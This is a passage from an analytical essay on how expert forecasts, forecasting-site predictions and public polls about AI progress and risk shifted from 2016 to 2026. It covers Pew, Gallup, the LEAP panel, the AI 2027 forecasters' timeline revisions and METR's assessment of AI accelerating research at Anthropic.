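| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Only the last survey's forecast falls between 15 and 25 years away, because the forecast date had moved closer. From 2016 to 2023, the forecast wait fell by 21 years, though only seven years passed. The surveys questioned different people and defined the goal differently, so the rise between the first two rows may mean nothing. But the AI Impacts surveys used the same definition throughout, and their forecast date did not move later. The complaint may be more accurate for earlier decades, and the date could still start moving later again.

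Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, changed their predicted dates much more. One of the site's two main questions on general AI is when a single system will pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and do well in a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. That is an easier goal than HLMI. According to Alexander, the predicted date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years. It fell sharply again around April 2022, to about 2030.

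Augenblick and Rabin's movement test cannot use these dates directly. Assuming a constant yearly chance turns each date into a probability that such a system will exist by 2045:

| When | Median date | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, before GPT-3 | 2055 | 39% |
| 2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | 74% |
| Early 2021 | 2048 | 46% |
| Mid-2022 | 2030 | 86% |

The squared changes add up to about 0.36, three times the fall in uncertainty of 0.12. This would be expected if people overreacted to GPT-3, reconsidered and then changed their minds again. A single series would need far more movement than 0.36 to prove that they were irrational. The crowd's membership also changes, and a forecaster who leaves can move the date as easily as one who reconsiders.

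The sharp drop in April 2022 followed a paper on PaLM, a Google language model built much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. One forecaster argued that the result was predictable but still removed uncertainty, because it confirmed that larger models kept improving as expected. Another thought the crowd's forecasts had been far from the field's views and were only then catching up. Both could be right, although a predictable result should not have changed anyone's forecast very much.

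The Metaculus date barely moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers' estimates, by contrast, moved only after chatbots became famous. When they answered the AI Impacts survey in the summer of 2022, a few months after the PaLM paper, they still put HLMI at about 2060. Metaculus users who follow AI questions read papers like PaLM's as they come out, while many of the researchers worked in other parts of the field and may have had no reason to think about general AI until everyone around them was talking about it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus date was about five years away by 2025, close to the date forecast in 2022.

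## The public since ChatGPT

Most people don't read research papers or follow forecasting sites, and they met the new language models through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The many polls on AI since then measure four things that news reports often treat as one: awareness (whether people know about AI and use it), expectations about what AI can do, worry, and the priority people give AI among public problems. These have moved by very different amounts since 2022. Nearly all the long-running poll series are American.

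### What people know and what they expect

The main exception comes from the polling company Ipsos, which has put the same statements to adults in about 30 countries since before ChatGPT came out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles the share who agreed:

| Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 64% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
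| AI products will profoundly change my daily life in 3–5 years | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Ipsos questioned 23,216 people for the 2025 round. The list of countries has changed over the years, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Self-rated understanding is a poor measure of awareness. Nearly two-thirds of people claimed a good understanding of AI before ChatGPT existed, and only slightly more did so in 2025. People's habits have changed much more. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half said they used chatbots, up substantially from the summer of 2024, and roughly a quarter used them every day.

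The share of people who expected AI to change their lives profoundly rose less than the share who were nervous about it. In the countries Ipsos surveyed, the share who expected such change rose six percentage points between 2022 and 2023 and then barely changed.

American data on what people think AI can do are patchier. The Sentience Institute, a research group, first ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans in 2021. It ran the second wave in April and May 2023, with almost identical wording and a fresh sample of 1,169 adults. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found statistically significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. Americans had become more likely to say that current AI can think analytically. They also felt more threatened by AI than before, and thought it more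 likely that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, would exist within 100 years.

The count of nine significant changes in 93 comparisons understates how much opinion moved. Four or five comparisons would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which small but real changes can fail to meet. Most of the questions are also about how people should treat sentient machines, which ChatGPT gave people little reason to rethink.

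The AIMS respondents' median forecast for sentient AI fell from ten years away to five, a change that was not statistically significant. The five-year median overstates how soon the public expects sentient AI, because the researchers left out people who said it would never happen. In the 2024 wave, 25% of respondents thought sentient AI was impossible. If a quarter of people say "never", the median for everyone is the date by which two-thirds of the others expect it, which must be later. In the LEAP panel, members of the public usually expected slower progress than experts did.

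Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a survey series with Bentley University, measured beliefs about ability more directly. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed moved to "about as well". The share answering "better" rose only for homework help, from 26% to 29%.

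These changes are small, given that language models went from failing most olympiad problems to winning gold in the same three years. They don't prove that the public underreacted, because skill at proofs is only weak evidence of skill at advising people on their savings or driving in snow. Respondents may also have compared AI with a good doctor or with an average one. A poll about mathematics would give clearer evidence, since the right answer to its question is known.

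### Worry since 2021

Pew Research Center asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series of responses, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks them down by age. The latest sample was 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

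| Survey | More excited | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew ran its second survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and found almost no change from 2021. The first two rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 question described AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. The 14-point jump came in the eight months after the December survey. Perhaps most people needed that long to hear about ChatGPT or try it. They may also have reacted to later events, including the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and a public warning in May from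 hundreds of researchers and company leaders that AI might cause human extinction.

Most of the newly concerned seem to have had mixed feelings before. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten percentage points between the two surveys, while the share who were mainly excited fell by five. If the two samples were alike, at least 14 in every 100 adults must have changed their answer.

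The jump also occurred outside America. Nervousness in the Ipsos countries rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, and then also levelled off. But Ipsos respondents became more positive about AI's benefits over the same years. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025.

Americans have kept changing their minds about AI since 2023, even though Pew's overall figure for concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

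The membership of these age groups changes slightly from year to year. About a quarter of those under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey, and they replaced people who have since turned 30. For this turnover alone to explain a 13-point rise, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, so it is much more likely that many young adults changed their minds. Pew could check this by following individuals in the standing panel from which it draws its samples, but these published figures are group totals.

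Other surveys also show a second rise in 2026. Gallup has regularly asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) reports that the share who worry stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021, then rose from 15% to 22% by 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The share roughly held steady for the next two years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports 27% for 2026, seven points higher than in 2025.

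In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Seventy-five percent of this age group now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 62% a year earlier. In Pew's surveys, which ask about the next 20 years, the share of under-30s who expect fewer jobs rose similarly, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

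Pew last polled the public in June 2026, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem that autumn. In an early October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This single poll cannot show whether the events of the summer and autumn changed anyone's mind.

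### Why worry did not become a priority

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. At the end of 2024, about 0.4% gave an answer that Gallup categorized as "Advancement of computers/technology". Epoch AI reports that 421 volunteers who forecast AI progress for 2025 gave a median forecast of 2% for the end of that year, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. Some of the volunteers forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to draw public attention.

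In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), less than 0.5% of respondents named technology as the most important problem in six of the first seven months of 2026, and 1% did in the other month. The next two readings were both 1%. Because of rounding, that could be a rise from just under 0.5% to just over it. Gallup usually surveys about 1,000 people, so 1% is about ten of them.

One reason for the gap is that people can tell Pew they are concerned about AI without ranking it against other problems. Someone equally worried about immigration and the price of food can still say so. In Gallup's question, people usually name AI only if they put it ahead of those other problems. They can name more than one, but the answers in July 2026 added up to only 133%, so most people didn't.

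The difference is larger because when few people give an answer, even a large shift in attitudes adds few percentage points to its share. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve, and that only the most worried 0.45% of people would name it as the top problem. If everyone's worry rose by the amount needed to take Pew's concerned group from 38% to 52%, the share naming AI would rise only to about 1.2%, even if nobody grew more worried about anything else. By the same reasoning, for the share to reach the forecasters' 2%, worry would have had to rise enough to take Pew's figure from 51% in August 2024 to about 72% a year or so later. Real attitudes may not follow a bell curve, but the example shows that 2% was a very high forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters chose a small round number.

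Gallup's categories may also hide some of the concern. Someone who fears that AI will take her job might answer "unemployment" or "the economy", and Gallup would not count her under technology. This could matter a good deal, because many Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs.

Even so, most people expect the losses to fall on others, and a problem that seems distant can alarm them without seeming urgent. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over 20 years, but Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of workers worried about their own job. Ipsos found the same pattern abroad. In both 2024 and 2025, only 11% of its respondents thought it very likely that AI would replace their own job within five years, and 56% thought it unlikely.

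The wording of a question can make AI look like a much higher priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing with that statement is easy because it doesn't ask people to rank AI above anything else. Answers also vary a lot between groups, as about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

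Support for restricting AI predates the surge in worry. In the AIMS survey, 58% of Americans backed a ban on developing sentient AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The share was 62% in 2023 and 66% at the end of 2024. These figures don't by themselves show that ChatGPT turned the public towards regulation, because a majority already backed the ban. The AI Index reports that 41% of Americans think federal regulation of AI won't go far enough, compared with 27% who think it will go too far.

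Politicians had little reason to treat AI as an issue that would decide votes in the November 2026 midterm elections. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff on the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Shortly before the vote, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

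Public opinion on AI can have an effect even when the issue is a low priority. Voters may care about a data centre next door, or punish a politician after an accident, without telling Gallup that technology is the country's main problem. A lawmaker will overestimate how many votes depend on AI by looking only at the 64% who think it is moving too fast, and underestimate how many people would welcome a law by looking only at Gallup's 1%.

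### Use, party, media and habit

Using AI more often does not appear to make workers more comfortable with it. The best evidence comes from *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026), which analyzes four rounds of a Gallup panel of American workers between 2023 and early 2026. In most rounds, 3% to 4% of workers thought it very likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to think so as occasional users, and the gap reached 6.7 percentage points in 2024.

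Using AI may have frightened these workers, but people whose jobs AI can do well also have more opportunities to use it and more reason to fear it. Makridis found that people in such jobs were more afraid than other workers, and that the gap began to widen in early 2026.

The panel surveyed the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could track changes within each worker, which rules out stable differences between workers, such as a gloomy temperament. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected at work, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their employer cared about their wellbeing. Frequent use therefore seems to worry people mainly when they don't trust what their employer will do with AI.

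When workers came to think their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another one, and their engagement at work was 0.20 standard deviations lower. The panel began after ChatGPT came out, so it cannot show the effect of the release itself.

Personal use of chatbots is a poor explanation for the national trend in concern about AI. Chatbot use has grown a great deal since the summer of 2024, but the overall level of concern in Pew's surveys has hardly changed. Sanders (2026) reports from a Gallup poll in February that use and fear have risen together among workers, so use may help explain which workers worry.

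Party loyalty better explains some of the later changes. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

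Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so part of this reversal may come from the wording. Still, Republicans were the more worried party under President Biden and Democrats are under President Trump, which suggests that people worry more about AI when the other party holds the White House. If so, falling concern in one party could have cancelled out rising concern in the other and kept the average flat. But party can't explain the jump in 2023, when nervousness rose by almost the same amount across some 30 countries with different politics. Republicans also haven't relaxed about AI in every respect, since their trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026. That was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

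Media coverage is a plausible cause of the first jump. Respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey said they had come across significantly more stories about AI than respondents had in 2021, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the coverage contributed to people's sense of threat. Pew's series is also consistent with this explanation, since concern rose during months of heavy coverage and not in the first two weeks. However, most people learn about improvements in AI through media coverage, so a survey can't easily separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the improvements themselves.

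People may also get used to AI. If that were the main process, worry should have fallen once the novelty passed. Americans aged 50 to 64 fit this pattern, as did the share of people who thought AI does more harm than good, which fell until 2025. Under-30s do not fit it at all. I tentatively think two separate causes are more likely than one. The first is a worldwide shock in 2023 at what chatbots could do, and the second is a later American worry about work, strongest among people starting their careers. The evidence for the second is weaker because no pollster has followed the same young adults through both periods and asked what changed their minds.

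### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a single event on people's beliefs, whereas polls record beliefs after months of mixed influences. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

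The audience answered an anonymous poll before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

These people's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. People who had known less about the subject moved more:

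| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people move up in the proportion observed with the hypothesis of an even split between up and down. It overstates the evidence for the first hypothesis because they chose the proportion after seeing the data. Averaging over every possible proportion instead gives a ratio of about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that this audience moved upwards, though neither ratio is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

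It makes sense that newcomers moved furthest, because they had heard fewer of the arguments and presumably held their estimates less firmly. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just heard several new and persuasive arguments might have decided that she had known only "a little" beforehand. That would produce some of the same pattern. The downward movement among experts came from only two people.

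The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Ninety-three percent of the audience already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Forty people took only the first poll, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the average shift looks larger than it was. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously.

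The audience could also guess which way Soares would argue. If audiences regularly move towards the speaker's view, they are making the mistake Carlsmith describes, of not allowing in advance for a change they could predict. A single audience's shift doesn't prove this, since the arguments may have been better than people expected.

Support for action also rose, though it was already high. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. The poll had no questions about particular laws or about whether people would put AI ahead of another problem. It therefore can't show whether a change in beliefs about danger would narrow the gap between how much people worry about AI and how much priority they give it.

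To find that out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to hear this talk, an opposing one or one about something else, and question them again months later. They would also need to choose their participants carefully. Many studies recruit from Prolific, an online platform. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,510 Prolific users with 1,099 people from a more representative American sample at the end of 2024. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific users had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the other group. The Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, and fewer of them supported a ban on sentient AI (57%, compared with 66%).

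Adjusting for age, politics and experience with AI did not reliably close these gaps. An argument that persuades people on Prolific might therefore have a weaker or stronger effect on the half of the representative sample who had no experience with AI.

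## Experts questioned again, 2022 to 2026

The talk at Harvard raised its audience's estimates of AI risk by about six percentage points in one evening. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters argued for months. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments but described the convergence between the two groups as minimal. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

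The odds implied by the two medians differ by a factor of about eight. If each group had thought the other equally well informed and equally good at weighing evidence, both should have ended near 1%. But each had some reason to discount the other's judgment. Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on political questions with fairly quick answers, and many knew less about AI. The experts knew more, but people often go into AI safety because they already think AI is very dangerous. Most participants had probably also heard the other side's main arguments before, so hearing them again gave them little reason to change their minds.

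### The same question, nine months apart

The LEAP panel can show whether events move people when arguments don't, because its organisers question the same people repeatedly. In the summer of 2025 they asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and in April and May 2026 they asked again. Panel members spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these average answers for 2026 (the top row is what remains after the others):

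| Level | Kind of technology | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. These were real revisions, because the question names a fixed year and the passing of nine months alone gave nobody a reason to raise their answer.

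The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of AI progress therefore seem to have narrowed their disagreement about AI's impact more than months of debate had narrowed their disagreement about its risks. However, LEAP publishes its results, so some superforecasters may have changed their forecasts because they had read the experts' forecasts.

Individual answers moved more than the averages suggest, and in both directions. Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. That is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time. If the large rises and the large falls each averaged 1.5 levels, together they raised the mean by only 0.06, so most of the increase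 came from small changes. Some of the large changes may be noise. The organisers could check by repeating the question after a week, when almost nothing would have happened to justify a new answer.

The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the gap between agriculture and the rise of humans is much larger than the gap between credit cards and electricity. In LEAP's first round, the average expert gave a 63% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity (level 8 or higher) and a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture (level 9 or higher). By 2026 the first had risen to 70% and the second only slightly, to 35%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 1.15. Among experts who answered twice, the share who thought level 8 was most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

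The panel also expected human-level AI much later than the forecasters discussed below. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. If that agreement happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

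### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can slowly load a dishwasher. In the rapid one, AI independently develops new cures for cancer. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which could bias answers towards faster progress. A co-author of the report replied that people had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes, and that some panel members thought it had already happened.

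The slow scenario says that AI will rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, so events since then have made at least part of it look less ambitious. The wording may still have had an effect in 2025. To test this, the organisers could give a random half of the panel a version whose slowest scenario has almost no progress.

The post also cites an earlier survey by the same institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. An effect that large is unlikely for the LEAP scenarios, because people find chances of 20% or 50% much easier to think about than very rare events. But the survey is a reason not to read much into small changes in anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

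The post's other objection, that the organisers had reported a predicted share of votes as a probability, was correct. They had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give that answer. So would a forecaster who is certain that the panel will be unanimous and sees a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid", but only this second forecaster is unsure about AI progress. By December 2025 the institute had corrected its description. A higher figure in a later round could mean that people expect faster progress, or that they expect the panel to be more willing to call the same progress rapid.

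### When AI began to solve famous problems

LEAP's repeated survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the year's largest surprise, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. According to Todd, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' late 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, about 28 years later than it did. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

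If researchers assumed a constant yearly chance, a median forecast of 30 years implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026, so very large updates were possible. The right size of update depends on why a person expected a long wait. Someone who thought that open problems require the same abilities as other research should now expect AI to do much more research of every kind. There is less to revise for someone who thought mathematics unusually suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, though that view should have led them to expect the breakthrough before 2054.

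The recorded reactions of mathematicians and computer scientists mostly express astonishment rather than give probabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #196*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responding to the run of proofs with "HOLY SHIT" four times. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This weakens one easy dismissal of the result, that such a long proof took only patience.

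Robert de Neufville, who gave up one of his reasons for doubting AI forecasters after the mathematics results, also revised his view of forecasting itself. He used to think forecasting depended heavily on judgment acquired by living in the world. He now thinks judgment matters less, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long, and an AI can do that analysis in half an hour. This resembles Hofstadter's conclusion that chess had never required thought. De Neufville used his conclusion to explain why he had underrated the machines, though it would have been a rationalization if he had used it to dismiss them.

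Others accept the results but doubt that AI will soon do most other work. A week after Anthropic's employee published the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions are useful because readers can soon check them against AI's actual progress outside mathematics.

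### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, have left one of the fullest records of individual forecasters changing their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
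|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's largest changes came earlier. In 2018 his median was around 2070, and in early 2020 it was around 2050. By November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. The older figures are rough because he and Lifland had to reconstruct some of them from statements about other milestones.

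Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart by January 2026, a much greater convergence than in the tournament. Some of their convergence clearly came from evidence. Lifland moved to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating scores on two benchmarks, and he moved again in late 2024 when AI did better at machine-learning research than he had guessed. Social influence may also have contributed. Lifland thinks his move to 2035 in mid-2024 came partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He also influenced Kokotajlo, who moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing.

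When the scenario's creators pushed back their dates in 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of disaster. Some compared 2027, the year the creators had thought most likely, with a new median, which exaggerated the change. The median is usually later than the most likely year because AGI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today. But Kokotajlo's median did move about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026, and elapsed time alone would explain only nine months of that.

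In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project explained that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so both men now thought horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower standard made his date earlier than the faster trend alone would have.

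The largest recent revision came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that everyone in the group now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had earlier given a 50% chance that it would exist before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

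These reversals don't show irrationality, even though they look erratic. If Kokotajlo assumed a constant yearly chance, his medians imply that his probability of AGI before 2028 fell from about 56% in January 2025 to 24% in January 2026. If it then rose to 50%, his total movement was about 0.17, well below all of Augenblick and Rabin's thresholds for a single series. A more useful question is whether the evidence in November justified such a large step.

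### What METR found at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues say a METR report was the largest single influence on their new forecasts. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

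Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment, as they would with a company's announcement of its own test result. METR deserves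 more trust than the company would, since it saw the data and has less to gain from the answer.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive of their models. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so if they had trusted that model completely, METR's findings would have had to be more than 24 times as likely under a speed-up of 1.7 or more than under a smaller one to make the larger speed-up more likely than not. That is a demanding standard for a range as wide as METR's. At the low end, a total speed-up of 1.3 times would mean a speed-up of only about 1.2 times from AI.

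They seem to have concluded instead that their model was wrong, which is reasonable when a forecast fails this badly, and they list possible reasons. Their main calculation kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker than it looks because several of them rely on Anthropic's own data. The main calculation also assumes that METR's central estimate is correct.

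Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. Overall progress depends on both algorithms and computing power, so if computing power grows as before, doubling the pace of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

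The agreement with the staff's figure is weak support. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, from April 2026, asked what question Anthropic had put to its staff in an earlier survey and how long the staff had spent answering it. Employees may confuse the time AI saves on one task with how much it speeds up their whole project.

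Karthik Tadepalli disputes AI's share of the credit. Growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that companies also use computing power to run experiments. The post uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

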